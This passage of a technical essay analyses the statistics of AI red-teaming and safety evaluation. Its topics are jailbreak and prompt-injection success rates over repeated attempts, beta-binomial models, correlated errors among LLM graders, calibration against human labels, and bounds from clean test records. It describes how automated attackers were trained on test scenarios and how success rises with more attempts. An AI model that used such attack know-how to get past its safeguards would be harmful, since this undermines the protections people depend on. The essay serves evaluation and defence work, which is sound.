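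For the older Claude Fable 5, the same card gives a one-attempt success rate of 0.6%, but also gives rates of 1.13% for attempts that a fallback model answered and 1.43% for attempts that Fable 5 answered itself. An average of those two rates can't be as low as 0.6%, so the figures must weight the scenarios differently or cover different attempts. Such a rounded average can mislead anyone who extrapolates from it without knowing how the tester calculated it.

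Making more attempts per scenario does not make the measured rate of success within k attempts much more precise, because each scenario contributes only one yes or no. In the Fable 5.1 coding test, 8,000 attempts across 40 scenarios produced at least one success in 31 of them. If the 40 scenarios were a random sample of the ones that matter, the 95% interval would still run from 62% to 89%.

### What the independence formula hides

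The formula overestimates average attack success after many attempts, so a developer might regard it as a safe approximation of that average, but it is unsafe for at least three other purposes.

Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 10% of coding scenarios within 200 attempts. An analyst who knew only that figure could assume the attempts were independent and estimate a one-attempt success rate of 0.05%. The measured rate was 0.3%, about six times higher.

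Red teams also repeat attempts to find scenarios where almost every attack succeeds. If attempts are independent and succeed 5% of the time on average, practically no scenario will have ten successful attacks out of ten. But the average is also 5% if every attack succeeds in one scenario out of 20 and none succeeds in the others, and an attacker who finds that one scenario needs only a single attempt.

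The formula also makes a campaign without a successful attack look more informative than it is. Suppose attacks succeed half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest, so the average success rate is again 5%. A tester picks five scenarios at random and makes 20 attempts at each. If the 100 attempts were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.6%. The actual chance is 59%, because that is how often none of the five scenarios is vulnerable. A campaign with no successes is therefore not strong evidence that the average rate is below 5%.

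The ranking of models can also depend on whether we count attempts or scenarios. In a computer-use test with 2,800 attempts per model, attacks succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, and five times against Claude Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore has a lower rate per attempt than Opus 5 but a higher rate per scenario. Anthropic treats the difference in attempt rates as noise, and with 14 scenarios, the difference in scenario counts is no more reliable.

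### The beta-binomial model

In the beta-binomial model, each scenario has its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. Two positive parameters, α and β, set the distribution's shape. The average rate is α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation between attempts at the same scenario is

ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

When α and β are large, all scenarios have rates near the average. When both are well below 1, most scenarios have rates near 0 or 1.

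The formula for success within k attempts follows from updating on each attempt. The model resists the first attempt with probability β/(α + β). That is evidence that the scenario is a robust one, and its effect is the same as adding 1 to β. After j unsuccessful attempts, the model therefore resists the next with probability (β + j)/(α + β + j). Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that it resists all k, so success within k attempts is

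1 − Πⱼ (β + j)/(α + β + j)

where j runs from 0 to k − 1. With an average rate of 5%, the results depend heavily on ρ:

| ρ | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 30% | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 14% | 23% | 31% |

For large k, the share of scenarios still unbroken after k attempts is proportional to k^(−α). In the last row, α is 0.05, so making ten times as many attempts reduces that share by only 11%.

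The same model gives the chance that all k attempts succeed as the product of (α + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to k − 1. With a ρ of 0.5, all ten of ten attempts would succeed in about one scenario in 170, compared with one in ten trillion under independence.

To estimate α and β, the tester counts the successes in each scenario. If c of n attempts succeed, the model gives that count a probability of

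C(n, c) × B(α + c, β + n − c)/B(α, β)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c attempts out of n, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software can compute. The tester multiplies these probabilities over all scenarios and chooses the α and β that make the product largest.

Developers seldom publish the counts for each scenario, but two totals are enough for a rough estimate of ρ. In the browser test of Fable 5.1, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, and 10 of the 110 scenarios had at least one success. Fitting a beta-binomial model to both totals gives a ρ of about 0.39. With ten attempts per scenario, the design effect is then 4.5, so the 1,100 attempts are equivalent to roughly 240 independent ones. The model also predicts a 17% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a scenario, compared with 93% if attempts were independent, but this prediction is untested.

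### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If the tester has already made at least k attempts per scenario, no Beta distribution is necessary. With c successes in n attempts, the chance that k attempts drawn from those n include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Averaging this over scenarios gives an unbiased estimate. The estimate requires a statistical model when k is larger than n, as it usually is for attackers who can automate thousands of attempts.

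In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well the beta-binomial model predicts attack success over more attempts than were sampled. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two graders. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request, enough to accurately measure the rate of success within 1,000 attempts. They then tried to predict that rate from a sample of 100 attempts per request.

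Their method, SABER, estimates α from the sample and starts from the measured success within n attempts, Sₙ. The prediction for k attempts is

1 − (1 − Sₙ) × (n/k)^α

SABER's predictions had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, SABER predicted 89% and the baseline predicted 65%, while the true figure was 88%.

The baseline in this comparison applies the independence formula, 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k, to each request separately, using the observed success rate for pᵢ, and then averages the results. This allows for differences between requests, but it tends to underestimate success, whereas applying the formula to the average rate overestimates it. If an attack works on a request 0.2% of the time, 100 attempts have an 82% chance of producing no success. The baseline then predicts a success rate of zero for any number of attempts,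 although 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success. The baseline was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations and exact in the other, because success there had already reached 100%.

Analysts can overstate the danger by pooling all requests into one success rate, which exaggerates how fast success grows with repeated attempts. They can also understate it by relying on each request's own observed rate, which misses requests that succeed only rarely.

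Feng and colleagues also found that attack methods may rank differently after many attempts than after one. On GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another for a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. A developer who prioritizes defences by single-attempt rates could therefore work on the wrong attack.

Their results also help testers decide how to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. With about 800 attempts, ten at each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points, slightly lower than 20 at each of 40 or five at each of 159. With 100 attempts per request, cutting the requests from 159 to 40 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

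### When some scenarios never give in

A Beta distribution gives every scenario a success rate above zero, so it predicts that enough attempts will eventually break all of them. If some scenarios can't be broken, for instance because the AI model lacks an ability the attack requires, the real curve levels off below 100% and the prediction for large k is too high.

The Opus 4.5 figures look like such a case. A Beta distribution that matches the rates for one and ten attempts predicts an 85% success rate within 100, well above the measured 63%. A simpler model fits much better. If attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the rest, the success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three data points are too few to establish that this is the true pattern, and the attempts may have drawn on a limited stock of attacks, which would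 also flatten the curve. Still, a single Beta distribution can be badly wrong later in a series even when it matches the early part.

In the SABER study, the Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the three failures to borderline test results or to an excess of requests with rates near 0 or 1. SABER's average error was 2.9 points in those three combinations and 1.2 in the other nine, and its largest error, 6 points, was also among the three, though Feng and colleagues note that its predictions remained competitive there.

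The analyst can add a third parameter, the share of scenarios in which the attack never succeeds. This share is hard to estimate because 100 attempts would all fail about 90% of the time in a scenario with a success rate of one in a thousand, and every time in one that is completely safe. An attacker with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed in the first scenario but never in the second. Telling the two apart requires more attempts or a reason to think the attack cannot work.

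The study also does not show how well SABER works on strongly defended models, because attacks succeeded on at least 72% of requests within 1,000 attempts in all 12 combinations. With only a few successes in total, as in the Fable 5.1 benchmark, the data would hardly constrain α. Long extrapolations also depend more on the grader's accuracy, because even rare false alarms accumulate over a thousand attempts.

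### What counts as one trial

The beta-binomial model assumes that attempts at a scenario are independent given the scenario's success rate. That is reasonable for an automated attack that starts afresh each time. But a skilled human attacker reads the AI's reply and adapts the next attempt, so the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next.

Kaur argues that each such adaptive campaign counts as a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last. A second independent trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first campaign.

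Suppose five red teamers each run a campaign of 100 probes, and one of them succeeds once. If each probe counts as a trial, the success rate is 0.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.005% to 1.1%. The rate per campaign is 20%, with an interval from 0.5% to 72%. A developer who wants to know whether a determined attacker would get through needs the rate per campaign, but its interval is wide because five campaigns are very little evidence.

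If attackers learn between attempts, assuming independence is also no longer guaranteed to overstate their chance of success within k attempts. If an attacker's first attempt succeeds 1% of the time but later ones succeed 10% of the time, a calculation from the first-attempt rate will far understate that chance. The only reliable way to measure it is to repeat entire campaigns of the relevant length.

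In automated red teaming, the same dependence can come from how the attacker was trained, where it is easy to miss. For the coding test of Fable 5.1, Gray Swan trained an attacker on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. All 8,000 attempts therefore came from one trained attacker. Its success rate was 9.26%, with a 95% interval of 8.6% to 9.9% if the attempts are treated as independent. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios.

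The narrow interval was roughly right for the first attacker on those scenarios, but it contained no information about other attackers. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because real attackers usually cannot train on the exact scenarios they will face, which is a fair reason to expect lower rates in practice.

### Clustering by attacker

Public competitions reduce reliance on a single attacker. In one 2026 prompt injection competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. Each participant has particular skills and favourite methods, so one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together and form a cluster.

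With equal shares, each participant would have made about 586 attempts. Even a tiny correlation matters in clusters of that size:

| ρ within participants | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 272,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | about 40,000 |
| 0.05 | 30 | about 9,000 |

These values of ρ are illustrative. An organizer could estimate the actual value from the competition's records, which link every attempt to a participant.

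The shares are also unlikely to be equal, since a few enthusiasts often contribute most of the entries in a competition. Unequal clusters increase the design effect, because the largest ones contain most of the correlated pairs. If the standard deviation of attempts per participant were twice the average, a ρ of 0.01 would reduce the effective sample size to about 9,000, as would a ρ of 0.05 with equal shares.

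Each attempt belongs to a scenario as well as to a participant, and these two groupings cut across each other. The analyst can calculate one variance with results clustered by participant, another with results clustered by scenario, and a third with results clustered by each combination of the two. The variance that allows for both groupings is

V(participant) + V(scenario) − V(combination)

The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms both count the correlation between attempts by the same participant at the same scenario. The estimate needs many participants and many scenarios. A competition with hundreds of participants may have only a few dozen scenarios, which limits what its results can show about new scenarios.

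Benchmarks built from competition entries have some of this structure too. For the version of its prompt injection benchmark in the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan removed duplicates from the submitted attacks and kept 1,804 that transferred well between models. These cover 37 scenarios, with an average of about 49 attacks each. Removing duplicates prevents copies of one attack from dominating, but different attacks by the same person may still exploit the same weakness.

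Selecting attacks that transferred well raises the success rate, because they are stronger than a typical entry. But participants often tailored their attacks to the models in the competition, which gives an advantage to models that were not in it. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that the competitors did not target. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the absolute rates probably understate what attackers could achieve by working on these models directly.

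### Repeating the same test

Repeating the same attack on the same scenarios will change the success rate somewhat by chance. The Fable 5.1 card contains a near-repeat of this kind. In the first coding test, safety classifiers passed most requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response and 99% of those to Fable 5. The two tests therefore mostly measured the same model, with the same attacker and scenarios. Their success rates were 9.26% and 9.70%, and attacks succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios in each.

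Scenario counts are less stable when successes are rare, because a single successful attempt can add a scenario to the count. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 without extended thinking succeeded in four scenarios, and in seven after Gray Swan added a safeguard that screens content for injected instructions. The number of successful attempts rose only from about 12 to 16 out of 8,000. The safeguard should not help attackers, so the increase was probably due to chance.

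Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied this variation by repeating attacks with five random seeds. They used four attack methods, two graders, and open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In most configurations, the success rates from different seeds were within 20 points of one another, but in one group of configurations they differed by as much as 50 points.

Much of that spread could be sampling error, because the test had only ten prompts and one changed result moved the rate by 10 points. If every prompt had a 50% chance of success, the rate from a single run would have a standard error of 16 points. The highest and lowest of five runs would differ by about 37 points on average, even if the seed had no special effect. The study shows how unreliable a ten-prompt test is, but not that seeds would matter as much in a larger test.

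Monteuuis and colleagues also asked the grader for repeated verdicts. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, rather than one, to count an attack as successful lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. They conclude that the usual single verdict inflates attack success. But requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row would lower the rate whenever verdicts vary, even if single verdicts were right on average. The stricter rule identifies attacks that work dependably, but a developer worried about persistent attackers needs to know how often at least one attempt works.

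They recommend averaging at least three seeds when the absolute success rate matters. For an automated attacker, a tester should repeat every step whose outcome could vary, including any training of the attacker, and report the spread of results across complete repeats.

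## Errors shared by graders and models

A tester can vary the prompts, attackers and random seeds and still use one automated grader for every completion. The grader's systematic errors then recur throughout the evaluation. Grading more completions averages out the random variation in its verdicts but not these errors, so the error bar narrows around a wrong failure rate.

### How a grader shifts the failure rate

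Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Its sensitivity, a, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, b, is the share of acceptable completions that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the grader will on average flag a share of

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and a model fails 1% of the time, the grader correctly flags 0.9% of completions and wrongly flags 1.98%. It flags about 2.9% in total, and more than two thirds of those flags are false alarms. With 10,000 completions, the 95% interval runs from 2.6% to 3.2% and excludes the true rate of 1%.

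The same grader makes a dangerous model look safer than it is. If the model fails half the time, the grader flags only 46% of its completions. The grader's false alarms and misses cancel out at a true failure rate of about 17%, so it overstates failure rates below that level and understates those above it.

### Repeated verdicts from one model

A language model may grade the same completion differently from one run to the next, so testers sometimes ask it several times and take the majority verdict. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much this helps. They used 250 items from VerifyBench, a benchmark in which graders decide whether a response agrees with a reference answer. People have recorded the correct verdict for each item. Seven open models graded each item ten times under each of three prompts.

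They calculated the correlation between ratings, ρ, separately for correct and incorrect responses, so that agreement about the truth would not inflate it. On the 150 items where about half the responses were correct, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At the median across all 42 combinations of grader, prompt and item set, treating the ten ratings as independent would make the standard error about 2.7 times too small. Collecting more ratings would hardly help. Even for the least correlated grader under the benchmark's own prompt, twenty ratings would be worth 1.89 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 1.99.

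This consistency can make a bad grader look accurate. Some statistical methods estimate a grader's error rates from repeated ratings, without human labels. The standard version assumes that ratings are independent once we know the right verdict. Under that assumption, a grader that almost always gives ten identical verdicts must almost never be wrong. Zhang and Martinez found that their graders were often consistently wrong, and the standard method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations. The method also estimated the share of incorrect responses that the grader accepted, but none of its 95% intervals for that share contained the value calculated from human labels.

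A beta-binomial version, which also estimates ρ, raised that coverage to 90% on the balanced items, but its intervals were about twelve times wider. The study covers one kind of grading and fairly small models, so ρ may differ for safety graders. Still, none of the graders tested came close to giving ten independent ratings.

### Panels of different models

Testers may hope that models from different companies make different mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of one grader's error across items, and ρ the correlation between two graders' errors on the same item. The average of M graders then has an error variance of

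σ²(1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M

If the graders' errors are independent, the variance of their average error is σ²/M, so nine graders would cut the variance to a ninth. When the errors have a positive correlation ρ, the variance can't fall below ρσ², however many graders the tester adds. This is the design effect again, with graders in place of completions. M graders reduce the variance as much as M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent graders would, and that number never exceeds 1/ρ.

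Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt.

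| Study | Panel size | Average ρ | Equivalent independent members | Limit for any panel size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

A ρ of 0.77 means that averaging the three forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error by only about 8%. But this correlation overstates how often the models make the same mistake, because events that nobody could predict also raise it. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome (coded as 0 or 1), so everyone who correctly gives a coin toss a 50% chance is off by 50 points in the same direction.

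The variance formula also leaves out any bias that the models share. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 points on average. The average of their forecasts is therefore 11 points too high, and adding models with the same bias would not reduce that error.

In Kohli's results, all nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single grader was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

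Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included items on which they disagreed, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. But the human annotators' errors were less correlated than the models'. A panel can be useful even when its members' errors are correlated. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, although it was far less reliable than 21 independent graders would be.

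Software engineers once relied on a similar hope. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of an anti-missile program and ran each on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests.

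Even so, eight versions failed together on some inputs. If every version had failed 1% of the time, more often than any of them did, the chance of eight independent failures coinciding in a million tests would have been less than 1 in 5,000. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the programmers which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also criticized testing two versions against each other and accepting any output on which both agree. A tester who treats agreement between two language models as proof of a correct grade makes the same assumption.

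### Which models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm with 71 models and HuggingFace with 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Leaving out all other questions prevents two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right.

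When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But one pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors with no publicly stated connection between the models, so using both as graders would in effect be using one.

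When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. Sharing a developer adds 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, and sharing a base architecture adds another 8 on HuggingFace. A stronger grader may therefore make fewer mistakes than a weak one, but its remaining mistakes may be more like those of other strong models.

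In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had fifteen open models estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly. Each model answered each of the 529 questions about 350 times. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten and averaged them for each model and question. Across the 105 pairs of models, these average errors had a mean correlation of 0.83. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate that figure, and measures that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67.

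For a given question, separate answers from one model had practically uncorrelated errors around that model's typical error, as Khalaf and colleagues found for different safety classifiers. The answers shared that typical error, which accounted for about 91% of the error variance in the median model. Averaging thirty answers therefore reduced a single answer's error by only 1.7%. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams using only one of the five, but the mixture was not clearly better than its best member. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the results little.

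The two studies differ on whether related models share more errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found an average correlation of 0.833 within model families and 0.825 between families, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models of the same generation had a higher correlation, 0.871 compared with 0.824, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons.

Much of the disagreement may come from the size of the effect. The HuggingFace data include more than 60,000 pairs of models, enough to detect a difference of a few points that Fortuna and Bertalanič's 105 pairs could miss. Kim and colleagues also counted identical wrong choices and adjusted for accuracy, while Fortuna and Bertalanič compared the size and direction of errors without that adjustment. All 15 of their models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which raises the correlation for every pair, whether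 or not the models are related.

*SynthAVE* found a larger family effect, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. It is more relevant to choosing graders because it measured grading errors directly, although some of the gap may come from pairs that differed only in their prompt. A grader from another developer is therefore a sensible choice, but all three studies also found substantial correlation between models from different developers, and none tested safety grading.

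A grader can also overrate a model that shares its errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. If both chose the same wrong answer, the grader marked it correct. Similarly, in a safety test, if neither model recognizes a piece of information as dangerous, the tested model could include it in an answer and the grader could pass that answer.

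### Safety graders checked against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated safety graders with human judgements on 100 requests from HarmBench, using five attack methods and four open models. People rated 6,642 completions for how far the model had complied with the harmful request. An automated grader based on StrongREJECT, a published scoring method, had already flagged all of these completions as harmful, but the human raters considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful.

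The study then tested four other safety graders on 2,746 of these completions, half of which the human raters had judged harmful. The graders' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This figure does not apply to all completions, because the sample excludes the many plain refusals that the first grader had passed, which are easy to judge. But attack success rates depend on the completions that a grader flags, which were the difficult ones in this study.

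The four graders also tended to be wrong about the same completions. When three were wrong about a completion, the fourth was right as rarely as 17% of the time. On some of the 100 requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously but consistently disagreed with the human raters. A tester who asked people to check only the completions that the graders disagreed on would have missed these cases.

False alarms especially inflate the measured success rates of attacks that make many attempts, because each completion is another chance for a mistaken flag. One of the five methods tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. In one comparison it had the highest success rate, but the lowest after *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct. This correction is rough, because a request with several flagged completions is more likely to have at least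 one harmful answer than a request with one. It also ignores misses, which the study could not measure because people labelled only completions that the first grader had flagged.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of grader can matter even without an attack. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to the older open model Llama 2-7B and sampled 100 answers to each. One check counted a request as a success if at least one answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The other used a language model to score whether an answer refused and how specific and convincing it was. The success rate was 100% under the phrase check and 50% under the scored check. With only one answer per request, both checks gave 0%.

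The phrase check overstated the danger because it could count answers as successes even when they were incoherent or unrelated to the request. But the true rate is not necessarily 50%, because Nguyen and colleagues had not validated their scoring model against people. They point out that disagreement alone does not show which grader is wrong. A separate program also helped select which answers to evaluate, so the gap may reflect selection as well as grading.

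### Calibration on human labels

If people label a sample of the graded completions, the tester can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity and correct the failure rate. Solving the earlier formula for p gives

p = (flagged share − (1 − b))/(a + b − 1)

In the first example this is (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88, which recovers the true rate of 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction based on sensitivity and specificity, with an interval that allows for sampling error in both the test and the human-labelled set. If q is the flagged share among n completions, and people have labelled m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable completions in a separate set, the standard error is approximately

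√( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²b(1 − b)/m₀ + p²a(1 − a)/m₁ )/(a + b − 1)

With 10,000 test completions, 100 labelled failures and 500 labelled acceptable completions, the standard error is 0.73 percentage points. The 95% interval for the failure rate extends from below zero to 2.4%. Unlimited test completions would reduce the standard error only to 0.71 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. To reduce it to 0.3 points with 10,000 test completions, the tester would need about 4,700 labelled acceptable completions.

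The divisor a + b − 1 measures how well the grader separates failures from acceptable completions. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless completions, an accuracy of 54% corresponds to a divisor of 0.08. This multiplies the standard error by 12.5, so correcting the results of such a grader is of little use.

The formula also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as in the labelled set. Suppose the grader's specificity is 98% for one model's completions and 97% for another's, and both models fail 1% of the time. If the tester calibrates on the first model and applies the result to both, the second model's corrected failure rate is 2.1%, more than twice the first's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to justify any calibration shared between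 models, and warns that even a small remaining bias can reverse a close comparison.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one grader's accuracy on answers to direct requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another. Adjusting the threshold at which a grader flags a completion did not solve the problem, because harmful and harmless answers received similar scores. Labels from an older model or a different attack are therefore a poor guide to a grader's accuracy on a new test.

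Labelling even a small share of the test items can help. When Zhang and Martinez used the human verdicts on 10% of their items, the average error in the estimated share of correct responses fell from 12.2 points to 2.7 where the grader was better than guessing. The improvement is somewhat exaggerated, because they chose labelled items with the same mix of correct and incorrect responses as the full set. The labels did not improve the grades of individual items.

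When failures are rare, people can instead check every flag. In the first example, the grader flags about 288 of 10,000 completions, and 90 of those flags are for real failures. Reading all 288 flagged completions would remove the false alarms without an estimate of specificity. About ten failures would remain among the 9,712 completions that the grader passed. These are much harder to find, because a random sample of 500 of those completions would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

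## What a test record without failures supports

If a test produces no failures, the ordinary standard error is zero, as though the tester knew the failure rate exactly. It is more useful to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean record would become very unlikely. If n tests are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

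p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of runs of 1,000 tests would have no failures.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). A new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, had caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule's upper bound on the risk was 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old agent, so the clean record was weak evidence that the new agent was safer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not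 yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

An upper bound on a rate is not an estimate of it. Drug-safety guidance uses the upper bound 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that people report only after a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this practice can make those side effects look more common than they are.

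In an AI evaluation, the bound also covers only the failures the grader flags. If the grader catches 80% of real failures, a bound of 0.3% on flagged failures becomes 0.3%/0.8, or about 0.4%, on real failures.

### A thousand attempts at ten scenarios

Suppose, as in the earlier red-team example, that a model fails half the time in 10% of scenarios and never in the rest, so its average failure rate is 5%. A tester picks ten scenarios at random and makes 100 attempts at each. If any of the ten is vulnerable, the test will almost certainly record a failure, so the chance of seeing none is about 0.9^10, or 35%. In more than a third of such tests, the tester would apply the rule of three to 1,000 attempts and report an upper bound of 0.3% for a model that fails 5% of the time.

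Counting scenarios instead of attempts gives a correct bound. With no failures in ten scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

The 26% figure also bounds the average failure rate, however the failures are distributed among scenarios. For a given average rate p, a clean record is most likely when each scenario either always fails or never fails, and its probability is then (1 − p)^10. One attempt at each of the ten scenarios would have given the same bound. The other 990 attempts lower it only if the tester can rule out some distributions of failures. For example, if vulnerable scenarios fail about half the time, the bound on the average rate falls to 13%. Without such an assumption, a bound of 0.3% requires about 1,000 independent scenarios.

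*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports that none of 20 components produced a false signal. This gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Dividing the same data into 54 finer units lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its verdict on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive, which is the right choice if units from the same component tend to agree.

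Failures concentrate in particular prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimated a separate pass rate for each prompt in JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. It found a 90% probability that the model passes less than 2% of the time on at least one prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead treats every response as an independent trial and extrapolates to sustained use. This extrapolation is unsafe when prompts differ in difficulty.

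### Why the effective sample size gives the wrong bound

A tester might try to correct the bound by replacing the number of attempts with the effective sample size. In the example with ten scenarios, ρ is about 0.47, so the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. With n = 21, (1 − p)^n gives a 34% chance of a record without failures at a 5% failure rate, close to the true 35%.

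But this agreement depends on how the failure rates are distributed. If they follow a Beta distribution with the same average and ρ, many scenarios have small but nonzero failure rates. These can often be revealed by 100 attempts, so the chance of a clean record is only 6%. The effective sample size is still 21 because it depends only on ρ and the number of attempts, while the chance of a clean record depends on the whole distribution.

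Kaur warns against this substitution for a more formal reason. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually fractional. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the nominal count and another from a beta-binomial or similar model.

The second interval needs a value for ρ, and Kaur's reporting template calls for either an estimate from the run or an upper bound. A run without failures cannot provide the estimate, because identical results contain no information about correlation. The tester has to take ρ from other models' results on the same prompts, or from an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed. A value near the high end of the range those results support is safer.

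### What a clean result can certify

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. The calculations are simple, so readers can check them without relying on Kaur's judgement.

The first calculation concerns false certification, which occurs when a model with an unacceptable failure rate passes every test. Its probability is (1 − p)^n if the prompts are independent:

| True failure rate | False certification with 520 prompts | With 2,100 prompts | With 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to keep it below 5% |
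|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

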